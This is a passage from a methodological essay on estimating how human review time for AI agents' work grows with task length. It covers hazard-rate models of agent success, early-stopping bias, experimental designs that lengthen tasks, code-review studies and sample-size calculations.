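The size of the distortion therefore depends on how quickly AI systems' chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, proposed the constant failure rate used above. Ord fitted it to METR's data on how often AI systems succeed at tasks that take humans different amounts of time. With a constant rate, each AI system has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time should then be 0.32 times its half-life. For the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged the fit by drawing exponential curves over METR's chart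 and called for a formal test.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data. The chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is task length and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. The Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve. In March, METR (2026) compared a wider set of curves by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull and most of the logistic versions again did similarly well.

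These curves give review times if we also assume that the first four hours of a 16-hour task, for example, are equivalent to a four-hour task. Zhao (2026) calls this the prefix assumption in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The chance that a reviewer gets past hour s is then the success rate on tasks of length s, so the average number of hours of work she reads is the area under the success curve up to L. If the AI system still succeeds on half of its four-hour tasks but κ is 0.6, the mean review times at 1, 4 and 16 hours are 8.3, 26.3 and 64.4 minutes, and the exponent is 0.74 instead of 0.64. A logistic curve with an 80% length one quarter of the 50% length gives an exponent of 0.71. The much flatter curve that Mertens and colleagues found in workers' ratings would give about 0.96.

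Zhao disputes that the data show a falling failure rate within tasks. If every task had a constant rate but some tasks were harder than others, the hard ones would fail early and the successes at long lengths would come mostly from easy ones. The combined curve would look as if the rate fell. In a simulation with constant rates and varying difficulty, fitting a Weibull curve gave a κ of 0.53. Zhao instead used repeated runs of the same task, because agreement between runs shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a rising rate, but in the newer data that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The mean review time depends only on the combined curve, as long as the prefix assumption holds and long tasks have the same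 mix of difficulty as short ones. The prefix assumption can't be tested with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths.

The combined curve may not be smooth either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI systems. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, and rose steadily with the logarithm of length elsewhere. Early stopping should therefore distort a study of very short tasks less than a study that includes tasks of several hours. Random errors in the recorded task lengths probably also make the measured curve too flat. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses at a task's length fall within a factor of four of the true length.

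Experiments that set the number of steps directly avoid this error in length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine AI models, mostly older ones, on artificial tasks of increasing length. A constant failure rate per step fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed near perfect and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step tool-use tasks. A constant failure rate would predict about 76% at 16 steps, but the model completed only 13%.

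Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising failure rate. But these averages include runs that had already gone wrong, and the AI models rarely recovered from an error. For a reviewer who stops at the first error, only the rate of first errors matters, and these averages don't isolate it. A more useful finding for review is that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run.

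The effect of early stopping also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten AI models on 396 tasks, and average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. A score that gives credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Early stopping would therefore flatten the curve much more for reviews of code than for reviews of processed documents, and a regression that pooled the two could attribute the difference to how people read.

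Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant rate implies, but they assume that tasks in their 30-to-120-minute group are only about four times as long as those in the shortest group. Measured in human working time, success falls far more slowly than a constant rate implies. A constant rate would reduce success from 76% at five minutes to about 0.2% at two hours.

### Keeping only accepted work

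In the simple model, dropping all rejected work removes the effect of early stopping, since reviewers should have read accepted work to the end. The accepted reviews then take 10, 40 and 160 minutes. In practice, the tasks that an AI system gets right are probably easier to check than the ones it gets wrong, and this selection becomes stronger as tasks get longer.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. Easy tasks take 5 minutes to read per hour of task length, and the AI system has a half-life of eight hours on them. Hard tasks take 15 minutes per hour, and the half-life is two hours. Reading everything would take an average of 10 minutes per hour of task length, with an exponent of 1. But hard tasks make up 44% of accepted work at one hour and only about 2% at 16 hours. Over the same range, the mean reading time for accepted work rises from 9.4 minutes to 82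 minutes, which gives an exponent of 0.79.

Zhao gives another example of how selecting on outcomes can mislead. In a calculation where the correct estimate was 1, dropping tasks that all or none of the other AI models had solved changed the estimate to 1.69.

### Adding a pass/fail variable

Another option is to keep all the reviews and add a variable for whether the work passed. In the simple model, with equal numbers of tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours, this raises the log-log slope for individual reviews from 0.48 to 0.82, still below 1. In a regression on minutes, it raises the estimated review time added by each extra hour of task length from 2.7 to 3.9 minutes, compared with the true 10.

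The variable is not enough because it adjusts failed reviews by the same proportion, or the same number of minutes, at every length. In the model, a reviewer of failed work reads 49% of a one-hour task, 44% of a four-hour task and 29% of a 16-hour task before stopping. Giving failed reviews their own slope would produce the right review time for accepted work in this model, but it is the same as analysing accepted work separately, which has the selection problem described above.

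### Recording where the reviewer stopped

It is better to record how much of the work the reviewer read. If she rejects a 16-hour task after reading the first three hours' worth, an analyst can pair her 30 minutes of review time with three hours of work instead of 16. In the simple model, every review then lies on the line T = 10 × hours read, so a fit gives the correct review time per hour of work and the correct exponent of 1.

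This correction assumes that the reviewer reads in order, or that the record shows which parts she read. It also assumes that the unread parts would take about as long to check as the parts she read, although only about 7% of reviews of 16-hour tasks would reach the last hour. If she saves her cross-checking for the end, reviews of rejected work will include none of it, and the data could leave out the work that makes review time superlinear.

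Tasks that fail sooner may also take longer to read per hour of work. In the example of easy and hard tasks, dividing total minutes by total hours read gives 9.7 minutes per hour for one-hour tasks but 7.5 for 16-hour tasks, because reviewers stop sooner on the hard ones. This bias disappears if the analyst averages each review's minutes per hour read, which gives 10 at every length. Set-up time would have to be recorded separately, because it would otherwise inflate the rate for a review that stops after five minutes.

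### Requiring complete reviews in a random subset

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by choosing some pieces of work at random and asking reviewers to read those to the end, even after finding a fatal error. Researchers can wait until a reviewer reports a fatal error to tell her whether she must finish, so that knowing this does not change how she reads before then.

Finishing the review of a 16-hour task takes 106 minutes longer on average than stopping at the first fatal error. Requiring complete reviews for a tenth of these tasks adds about 11 minutes per review, or a fifth of the total review time. The complete reviews measure the full reading time at each task length, and the other reviews show how much time early stopping saves in practice.

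Once a reviewer knows the work will fail, she may skim the rest, so seeding errors in the later parts helps check how thorough she is. She also needs a rule for parts that depend on the error. If a report's main figure is wrong, she could check whether the later sections follow from it, or treat them all as wrong, which would take much less time.

### When rejected work takes longer

Rejection can also lengthen a review, because the reviewer may have to find out what went wrong and explain it. If she stops at the first fatal error and then spends a fixed d minutes writing feedback, the mean time becomes (b/h + d)(1 − e^(−hL)). The mean rises by the same proportion at every task length, so the exponent is still 0.64.

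The bias reverses when diagnosis takes longer for longer tasks. Suppose she reads everything, and failing work takes twice as long to review as passing work because she has to trace each problem to its source. The mean review times at 1, 4 and 16 hours are then 11.6, 60 and 310 minutes, and the exponent is 1.19. Reading time still grows linearly with task length, so an analyst who ignored failures would overestimate the exponent here, but would underestimate it if she stopped at the first serious error.

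Rejected work may also be resubmitted. If the AI system starts again from scratch after each rejection, and its attempts are independent, a task needs e^(hL) reviews on average. With early stopping, the total review time per accepted task is then (b/h)(e^(hL) − 1), which is 10.9 minutes at one hour, 57.7 at four hours and 866 (over 14 hours) at 16 hours. The exponent is 1.58, compared with 0.64 for a single review. Most systems would repair the rejected work instead of starting over, and the reviewer might then recheck only the changes, which would take far less time. But a staffing plan based on the time per review would omit repeat reviews, so the records need to link every resubmission to the original task.

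## Experiments that change length and hold difficulty fixed

In records of past reviews, task length always varies with something else, such as the kind of work, the seniority of the reviewer or the chance of an early rejection. Researchers can separate length from these factors by lengthening tasks on purpose and randomly assigning reviewers the short or long versions. They then have to decide which features of a task to hold constant, since different ways of lengthening it preserve different features.

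### Four ways to lengthen a task

The simplest way to vary length while holding difficulty fixed is to join independent items. Researchers could collect eight unrelated bug fixes to one program and give a reviewer one, two, four or all eight as a single task. Each fix is the same whether it appears alone or with others, so its difficulty stays constant. Joining fixes also reduces the percentage error in measured length. If the recorded working time for each fix is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the total for eight is off by only about 15%, because independent errors partly cancel. However, reviewers have nothing to compare between unrelated fixes, so joined tasks can't measure cross-checking.

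Researchers can also repeat one kind of step, for instance by having an AI system convert 10, 100 or 1,000 dates to a new format. Each step needs the same knowledge, so the difficulty per step stays constant. But reviewers don't have to check every step. After 50 correct dates, a reviewer may spot-check the rest or write a script, and the fitted exponent would then reflect that shortcut rather than the time needed to read every date.

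A third option is to cut a long task at several points. Some reviewers check the first hour of the work, others the first four hours, and others all 16. The subject, instructions and AI system stay constant, and the parts keep their real dependencies on each other. This would provide the same task at more than one length, which METR's data lack. But if the AI system did routine preparation first and the hard part last, a larger share of the work in the longer cuts is hard. Choosing the starting point at random as well roughly evens this out, though reviewers then need an explanation of the earlier work, which adds to their set-up time. Reviewers also need a standard for judging unfinished work.

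A splitting experiment presents the same change either whole or in parts. The content and total amount of work stay constant, and only the number of reviews and the amount of material in each differ. Most of the relevant experiments with human reviewers use this method.

### Two meanings of "the same difficulty"

If an AI system makes an error in 5% of the items it produces, whatever the length of the task, a one-item task has a 5% chance of containing an error, an eight-item task 34% and a 64-item task 96%. Longer tasks are much more likely to contain an error even though their items are no more difficult. If researchers instead plant exactly one error in each task, tasks of every length are equally likely to be wrong, but the errors are sparser in longer tasks, so a reviewer of the 64-item task has to find one bad item among 64.

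Holding difficulty fixed can reasonably mean keeping either errors per item or errors per task constant. The choice affects review time because reviewers spend time on the errors they find. In the running example, set-up takes 20 minutes and each item takes 10. If writing up each error adds five minutes, a one-item task with one error takes 35 minutes. An eight-item task with one error in every item takes 140 minutes, and the exponent between the two lengths is 0.67. With only one error in the whole task, the eight-item task takes 105 minutes, and the exponent is 0.53.

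Researchers can separate the effect of errors from the effect of length by varying the two independently. If eight-item tasks with eight errors take 35 minutes longer to review than eight-item tasks with one error, each error adds five minutes. Subtracting that time for every error leaves 30 minutes for one item and 100 for eight, which gives an exponent of 0.58 for reading alone. A staffing forecast needs to add back the time for errors at the rate the AI system actually makes them.

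### A three-arm design

An experiment with three arms (groups of reviews done under different conditions) can estimate the set-up time, the time per item and the cross-checking time at a single length. All three arms use the same n items, each of which takes 10 minutes to check by itself. Let a be the set-up time and k the time needed to check one linked pair of items against each other. The table gives the total review time when a is 20 minutes, k is one minute, n is eight, and every pair is linked, which makes 28 pairs.

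| Arm | Total review time | Total for eight items |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed separately | n(a + 10) | 240 minutes |
| Items reviewed together, independent | a + 10n | 100 minutes |
| Items reviewed together, linked | a + 10n + k × number of linked pairs | 128 minutes |

An analyst who knew only the three totals could recover all three costs. Reviewing the items separately requires seven more set-ups than reviewing them together, and takes 140 minutes longer, so a set-up takes 20 minutes. Removing it from the 100 minutes leaves 80 minutes for eight items, or 10 each. The links add 28 minutes for 28 pairs, or one minute per pair. (The interaction curve used earlier gives 132 minutes at this length because it allows 10.5 minutes per part.)

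Three totals always fit three unknown times exactly, so they can't test the model. Repeating the experiment with four items provides a check. The model predicts totals of 120, 60 and 66 minutes, and a linked total well above or below 66 would mean that the time each link adds depends on the number of links.

The separate reviews need different reviewers, or long gaps between them, because a reviewer who checks eight items from one program in a row remembers the program after the first. If each later set-up took her five minutes instead of 20, the separate reviews would total 135 minutes and the estimated set-up time would be only five minutes. That estimate might be right for an organisation whose reviewers stay on one project, but it is too low for reviewers who are new to the program.

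If the items are short memos, for example, each pair of memos in the linked arm could share a figure that has to agree. The same sentences in the independent arm could contain unrelated figures, which keeps the amount of text the same. Reviewers in the independent arm should know that the memos don't depend on each other. Otherwise they may look for inconsistencies anyway, and the difference between the arms will understate the time that cross-checking takes. If reviewers in the linked arm have a list of the links, they save the time that a reviewer of real work spends finding out what depends on what. A second linked arm without the list would measure that time.

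### Reviewing a change whole or in two parts

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* comes close to comparing two of these arms. Its 28 participants, 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students, reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Pac-Man-style game written in Java. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved a method from all the enemy classes into their parent class. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each change. The researchers sorted participants by experience and knowledge of the game, then assigned them to the groups at random.

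Review time, with breaks removed, averaged 853 seconds for the whole change and 802 seconds for the split one. The medians were 831 and 759 seconds, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.66). The researchers had planted three faults in the code, so each group of 14 could have found 42. Thoroughness was similar, with 20 found by the group with one pull request and 17 by the group with two. The clearest difference was in false alarms, with six in the first group and one in the second (p = 0.03).

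A failure to find a difference among 28 people is weak evidence that there is none. The paper's 95% intervals, 99 to 1,607 seconds for the whole change and 140 to 1,463 for the split one, are roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so they show how much individual reviewers varied, not how uncertain the averages are. Based on the uncertainty in the averages, calculated from the same standard deviations, splitting could have saved up to about 330 seconds (39%) or added up to about 230 (27%).

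Even a precise estimate of zero would be hard to interpret. Under the interaction model, reviewing a task of length L whole takes a + bL + cL², while reviewing two halves takes 2(a + bL/2 + cL²/4), or 2a + bL + cL²/2. Splitting therefore changes review time by

a − cL²/2.

When a task is split in half, the reviewer spends time on a second set-up but saves the time needed to compare the halves. The total review time doesn't change if both amounts are zero, or if both are large and equal. With a = 20 and c = 0.5, as in the running example, they are equal for a task of about nine hours.

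| Task length | Reviewed whole | Reviewed in two halves | Change from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30.5 min | 50.25 min | +19.75 min |
| 8 hours | 132 min | 136 min | +4 min |
| 64 hours | 2,708 min | 1,704 min | −1,004 min |

A study of eight-hour tasks would probably find that splitting them makes no difference to review time. A reader might conclude that review time is proportional to length, even though set-up takes 20 minutes of the review and cross-checking takes 32.

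*The effects of change decomposition on code review* suggests this kind of cancellation as one explanation for its result, since reviewers with two pull requests had to close one and get oriented in the next. Their median time to find a second fault was 375 seconds, against 222 for the other group, but only six people in each group found a second fault (p = 0.17). Set-up was probably short for everyone, because participants had already added three small features to the game before the timing started.

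Splitting the change into more parts would separate the fixed time per review, a, from the time that grows with the square of length, cL². With m equal parts, total review time is ma + bL + cL²/m. For the eight-hour task, this is 132 minutes whole, 136 in two parts and 168 in four. The step from one part to two gives a − cL²/2 = 4, and the step from two to four gives 2a − cL²/4 = 32. Solving the two equations gives a = 20 and cL² = 32.

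The formula also assumes that nobody has to check the halves against each other after the split. That is reasonable for two unrelated changes that happened to arrive together. If the halves depend on each other, splitting them saves time only because nobody compares them, and reviewers would miss an inconsistency between them.

### Splitting without a second set-up

*Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) kept the parts of each divided change inside one review. The 18 participants, all computer science students, reviewed 12 changes from four open-source Java projects. Each change dealt with more than one issue. Each participant saw six changes as a list of files in one session, and in the other session saw the other six divided by a program into slices, which are groups of related lines. Half the participants started with the slices. The two sets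 of changes had 229 and 226 changed lines.

Participants took an average of 35.92 minutes for six changes when they saw files and 40.60 minutes when they saw slices. A one-sided test, which could detect only a reduction in time with slices, found no evidence of one (p = 0.81). Participants' average score on questions about the changes was higher with slices (9.40) than with files (7.94, p = 0.01).

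Since the slices didn't require a second set-up, the splitting formula predicts that review time would fall or stay the same. It rose by 13%, perhaps by chance. Tao and Kim conjecture that participants needed time to get used to an unfamiliar display, which the formula leaves out. Participants also scored better with the slices, so the two times are for different levels of thoroughness. They might have matched their earlier scores in less time with the slices, but the experiment can't show how much less, because nobody controlled how long they spent.

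Both splitting experiments used changes that were easy to split because they dealt with more than one issue. Tao and Kim found only 78 such changes (17%) among the 453 they inspected. The parts of such a change have little to do with each other, so splitting it saved reviewers few comparisons between parts. The experiments provide little evidence about the other 83%, in which cross-checking is more likely to matter.

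### Small and large changes in one experiment

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), varied size more widely. They had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Each developer reviewed a small change first, then two large ones in random order. The researchers planted extra defects in all three changes.

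| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Separate pieces of changed code | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Defects in the code | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean review time | 8.49 min | 23.85 min | 26.88 min |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

With length measured in lines, the exponent is 0.37 between the small change and change A, and 0.57 between the small change and change B. Change A has twice as many lines as change B but took less time to review, probably because much of it was code that had only moved, while B was algorithmically more complex. Counting pieces of changed code instead of lines gives 0.64 and 0.59, which are much closer. Lines were a poor measure of length here, and difficulty per line varied. Defect density also varied, with about 97 defects per thousand lines in the small change, 18 in change A and 43 in change B.

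All these exponents are probably too low for a fixed standard of thoroughness, because reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the large changes. Harder defects don't fully explain the drop, since reviewers also missed more mistakes of the same kind. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers noticed that two values were in the wrong order in a call, but only nine of the 25 who reviewed change A as their first large change noticed one such mistake in it. A rough correction assumes that each extra minute finds a constant share of the remaining defects. Reviewers would then have needed about 52 minutes instead of 25 to find 59% of the defects in a large change. This raises the exponent in lines, averaged over the two large changes, from 0.46 to 0.76.

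A large change's position in the review order affected review time about three times as much as which of the two large changes it was. The first large review took 30.03 minutes on average and the second 20.69, although the same two changes appeared in both positions. The estimated exponent in lines is 0.53 using only the first large reviews and 0.37 using only the second. Reviewers might have sped up because they had learned the code or tired of the task. They found an average of 3.68 defects in the first large review and 2.98 in the second, which fits tiredness or fading motivation better than learning. The small change served as a warm-up, so its time also includes getting used to the review tool and an unfamiliar program, which makes the slope too flat.

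Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews. On average, they had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change. Baum and colleagues drew three €200 prizes among those who stayed and found more defects per hour than the median. This rule rewards speed as well as care, so a reviewer could skim the long changes.

Baum and colleagues recognised that their experiment could not separate size from complexity, and suggested a follow-up with artificial code changes. They also asked what would happen if researchers could get smaller changes only by dividing the work unnaturally. The three-arm design is one way to run that follow-up. Baum and colleagues published data on individual review sessions, so an analyst could already estimate how much review times vary between people before designing the new experiment.

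### Lengthening tasks for AI models

Researchers who test AI models have gone further in holding difficulty fixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The prompt supplied the dictionary and each turn named the words, so the models needed no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers could lengthen the task by adding turns or by adding words to each turn, without introducing a new kind of step.

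Accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly available models in the main test, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. If errors came at a constant rate, as in the early-stopping model, and were never corrected, a model with 99% accuracy per step would succeed half the time on runs of 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy would do so on runs of 693 steps.

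To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The models' accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even though the record stayed the same length. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models still showed it, but models that reason at length before each answer did not.

The results are about AI models, many of them old, but two of the methods transfer to human reviewers. Giving reviewers a checklist and all the reference material would hold constant the knowledge each item requires, as the dictionary did. Rewriting earlier parts of the work would show whether a reviewer slows down because the task is long or because she has already found errors in it. In an eight-item task, for example, researchers could put two errors in the first four items for half the reviewers and none for the other half,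 then compare how long the two groups take on the last four items, which would be the same for everyone.

The accuracy figures do not transfer to human review time. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task with practice, the opposite of what they found in models. Their experiment also measured accuracy rather than checking time. A person with a spreadsheet could check the final total in a minute or two regardless of the number of turns, so the exponent for human review time on this task would be near zero.

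The result on errors matters when researchers build long tasks out of AI work. If they join the outputs of eight separate short runs, each item has the error rate of a short run. One long run by a model that self-conditions would contain more errors, clustered after the first one. Sinha and colleagues also found signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They caution, however, that success on their artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real tasks, where a model can choose among many actions and several plans may be correct.

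### Dependencies, learning and short sessions

Critics of joined tasks can object that real long tasks are full of dependencies, which is why many people expect review time to be superlinear. The linked arm partly answers this objection by measuring how much review time a dependency adds. It can't show how many dependencies a real task has, and the exponent depends on that number. Suppose each link takes one minute to check. If every item links to every other, a 64-item task has 2,016 links and takes 2,676 minutes to review. If each item links only to the three before it, the task has 186 links and takes 846 minutes. Between eight and 64 items, the exponent is 1.46 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

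So researchers also have to count links in real work. For code, a program can do some of the counting. Tao and Kim's tool traces which changed lines affect each other and groups lines that changed in the same way. Its groups matched those of human judges for 69% of the 78 changes with several issues. A version of it could measure how the number of links grows with length in AI-written changes. For reports and analyses, people would need to mark which passages rely on which.

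Learning and tiredness are harder to classify as errors. If a reviewer speeds up during a long review because she has come to know the work, that saving is a real effect of length, and removing it would bias the forecast. If she speeds up because she did another review an hour earlier, the experiment caused the saving. Varying the order across reviewers balances out carry-over between reviews if each length appears equally often in each position. The small change in the jEdit experiment did not meet this condition. Giving each person only one review removes carry-over, but differences between people then add noise. In the experiment with the Java game, the standard deviation of review time was over 40% of the mean in both groups.

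Learning within a review can also distort the three-arm estimates. Suppose each item in a joined task takes 5% less time than the one before. The eight independent items then take 67 minutes instead of 80, and the three-arm calculation gives a set-up time of 21.8 minutes and 8.2 minutes per item. Neither figure correctly describes any part of the review. Recording when the reviewer moves from one item to the next would show the time per item falling steadily from 10 minutes to 7.

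Laboratory reviews are also short. Participants spent about 14 minutes reviewing the Java game and a median of 84 minutes on the whole jEdit experiment, including the questions. In the interaction model, cross-checking takes less time than set-up until tasks are more than six hours long, and an eight-hour task takes over two hours to review. Experimenters can put many links into a short task and use a session of an hour or two to measure how much review time each link adds, but the estimate applies to long tasks only if a link adds the same amount of time there.

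That may be false, because reviewers forget. Baum and colleagues tested 45 of their participants on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Those with better scores found more of the defects that required combining separate parts of the code, but the correlation was small (0.24), and it was about zero for other defects. Suppose a reviewer remembers the last seven items, so checking a link to one of them takes one minute, while checking a link to an older item takes three because she has to reopen it. In an eight-item task, she remembers everything and the total is still 128 minutes. In a 64-item task, 1,596 of the 2,016 links go back more than seven items, and the review takes 5,868 minutes instead of the 2,676 predicted from the short experiment.

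Researchers could look for this effect without commissioning reviews of that length. They could place the two halves of a link far apart in a task of moderate length, or have the reviewer read the two halves a day apart. Cutting real long tasks at several points would test the effect more directly but take much more reviewing time. Even at one minute per link, a single review of the fully linked 64-item task would take an expert about 45 hours, more than a working week.

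## Which lengths and how many reviews can tell the curves apart

Over a short range of task lengths, quite different curves fit the same review times almost equally well. This makes it hard to extrapolate from short tasks, which researchers have a reason to do because long tasks take the longest to review.

### Why the curves look alike over a short range

In the running example, T = 20 + 10L, so reviews of one-, two-, four- and eight-hour tasks take 30, 40, 60 and 100 minutes. A log-log regression on these four points gives the power law T = 28.4·L^0.58.

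| Task length | Fixed-cost curve | Fitted power law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 min | 28.4 min | −5.5% |
| 2 hours | 40 min | 42.4 min | +5.9% |
| 4 hours | 60 min | 63.3 min | +5.5% |
| 8 hours | 100 min | 94.6 min | −5.4% |
| 128 hours | 1,300 min | 472 min | −64% |

The power law is within 6% of the true curve at all four lengths in the study, but at 128 hours it predicts barely a third of the true time. The fixed-cost and interaction curves are just as easy to confuse. At those four lengths, the fixed-cost curve 15 + 14L stays within 5% of the interaction curve 20 + 10L + 0.5L², but at 64 hours it gives 911 minutes instead of 2,708.

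Two departures from a power law can also cancel each other out. Suppose reviewers take 20 minutes to set up, read at 10 minutes per hour of task and stop at the first fatal error, and the AI system succeeds on half of its four-hour tasks. The average review times at the four lengths are then 29, 37, 49 and 63 minutes, and a power law with an exponent of 0.38 fits them within 2%. At 128 hours this power law predicts 179 minutes, but the true average has leveled off at 78 minutes.

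Biochemists have the same difficulty with models of reaction networks. In *Optimization of Time-Course Experiments for Kinetic Model Discrimination*, Lages, Cordeiro and colleagues (2012) note that several models often fit the data equally well but make very different predictions.

### Testing for a bend

The upward bend of the fixed-cost and interaction curves on logarithmic scales is easy to measure if a study uses four lengths at equal ratios, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Let m₁ to m₄ be the mean logarithms of review time at the four lengths, from shortest to longest. Then

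bend = (m₁ + m₄)/2 − (m₂ + m₃)/2.

The bend is zero for a power law. For the fixed-cost curve at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the outer two means average 4.0032 and the inner two average 3.8916, so the bend is 0.1116. At 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, where the reviews take 30, 60, 180 and 660 minutes, the bend is 0.3031.

The number of reviews needed depends on how much individual reviews vary. If the logarithm of a single review time has a standard deviation of 0.6, and each length has n independent reviews, the standard error of the bend is 0.6/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bend with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true bend has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Therefore

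n = (2.8 × 0.6/bend)²,

which is 227 reviews per length for the short range and 31 for the long one. The long range also reduces attenuation if the lengths contain error.

The 0.6 is a stand-in, because it comes from the time people take to do tasks rather than to check them. Lijo reanalysed METR's first trial of AI tools and found a spread of 0.60 in log time without AI and 0.66 with it, after adjusting for developers' forecasts. Review times in the experiment with the Java game varied less, with a spread of about 0.4 in log time. With a spread of 0.4, the two designs would need about 101 and 14 reviews per length.

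Detecting a bend of 0.1116 takes hundreds of reviews because the effect is small. The outer reviews take about 12% longer than a straight line through the inner ones would predict. Lijo calculates that the smallest effect METR's trial could reliably detect with its 246 tasks was about 25%, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks.

Researchers need far fewer reviews to estimate the slope than to estimate the bend. Seven reviews at each of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours would be enough to show that an exponent of 0.58 is below 1. A small study can therefore show that review time grows sublinearly over the lengths it tested, but not whether that continues beyond them.

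Set-up time and cross-checking both bend the line upwards, so a bend also doesn't show which one is the cause. The log-log slope of the fixed-cost curve, which represents set-up time, never exceeds 1, so a slope above 1 between long tasks would rule that curve out. The interaction curve, which represents cross-checking, has a slope of 1.57 between 16 and 64 hours. If that curve is correct, ten reviews at each of these two lengths would give an 80% chance of showing that the slope is above 1.

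All these numbers hold only if the reviews are independent, which requires many different tasks at each length. If half the variance comes from differences between tasks of the same length, and the 31 reviews at each length cover only five tasks, the chance of detecting the bend with tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours falls from 80% to about a third.

### The cost in expert hours

The total review time is the number of reviews multiplied by the time each one takes. One review at each of the short lengths takes 230 minutes in total, and one at each of the long lengths takes 930 minutes.

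| Task lengths | Reviews at each length | Total reviews | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours | 227 | 908 | 870 |
| 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours | 31 | 124 | 480 |
| 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, fewer long reviews | 74, 52, 30 and 16 | 172 | 355 |

The wide range takes little more than half as much review time as the narrow one, although each 64-hour task takes 11 hours to review and these reviews account for 341 of the 480 hours. Researchers can cut the total by another quarter by doing more short reviews and fewer long ones. Total review time is lowest when the number of reviews at each length is inversely proportional to the square root of the time one review takes, as in the last row.

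If the curve describes the typical (geometric mean) review and review times are lognormal with a spread of 0.6, the average review takes about 20% longer than the typical one, so a budget should allow about 1,040, 575 and 425 hours.

### Comparing reviewers with themselves

If every reviewer checks one task at each of the four lengths, researchers can calculate a bend for each reviewer. This removes differences in reviewers' general speed, as reviewer fixed effects do.

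How much this saves depends on how much of the variance comes from reviewers' general speed. If half of it does, the number of reviews per length also halves, to 114 for the short range and 16 for the long one. The long design would then need 16 reviewers and 248 expert hours instead of 480. With so few people, the test needs a small-sample correction, which raises the number of reviewers to about 18.

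Each of these reviewers has to work for 15.5 hours, about two full days, and some may drop out before the longest task. The saving is smaller if reviewers differ in how they respond to length as well as in speed, since differences in response to length don't cancel. A pilot in which each person reviews two tasks of the same length would show how much of the variation comes from the reviewer.

### Choosing lengths where the curves disagree

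Lengths at equal ratios are convenient but not the most informative. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2012) describes a criterion that Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975. The researcher treats one curve as true and fixes its parameters. For each possible set of lengths, she fits the rival curve as closely as possible to the true one and measures the squared gap that remains. She then chooses the lengths, and the share of observations at each, that make this gap largest. For lognormal data, the relevant gap is between the logarithms of the two curves, as *Asymptotic Properties of a Neyman-Pearson Test for Model Discrimination* (Wiens, 2009) shows.

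If the fixed-cost curve is true, the rival is a power law, and tasks can last from 1 to 64 hours, the best design uses three lengths, with 29% of reviews at 1 hour, 50% at 5.8 hours and 21% at 64 hours. The curves are furthest apart at the two ends and near the middle, where the bent fixed-cost curve is furthest below the straight power-law line. Matching the 80% power of the earlier designs takes 92 reviews (27, 46 and 19 at the three lengths) and 282 expert hours.

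Dette and colleagues simulated a related problem, telling a straight line from a cubic curve with 48 observations. When the cubic term was 2, the test detected it 64% of the time with four equally spaced points and 90% of the time with the optimal design.

Reviews at only three lengths can't test the interaction model's shape, because the model has three coefficients and can pass exactly through the three means. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) shows that, when one linear model is a special case of another, the best design for telling them apart usually has too few points to estimate the larger one. Adding a few reviews at a fourth length, such as 20 hours, would provide a check of the interaction model's shape.

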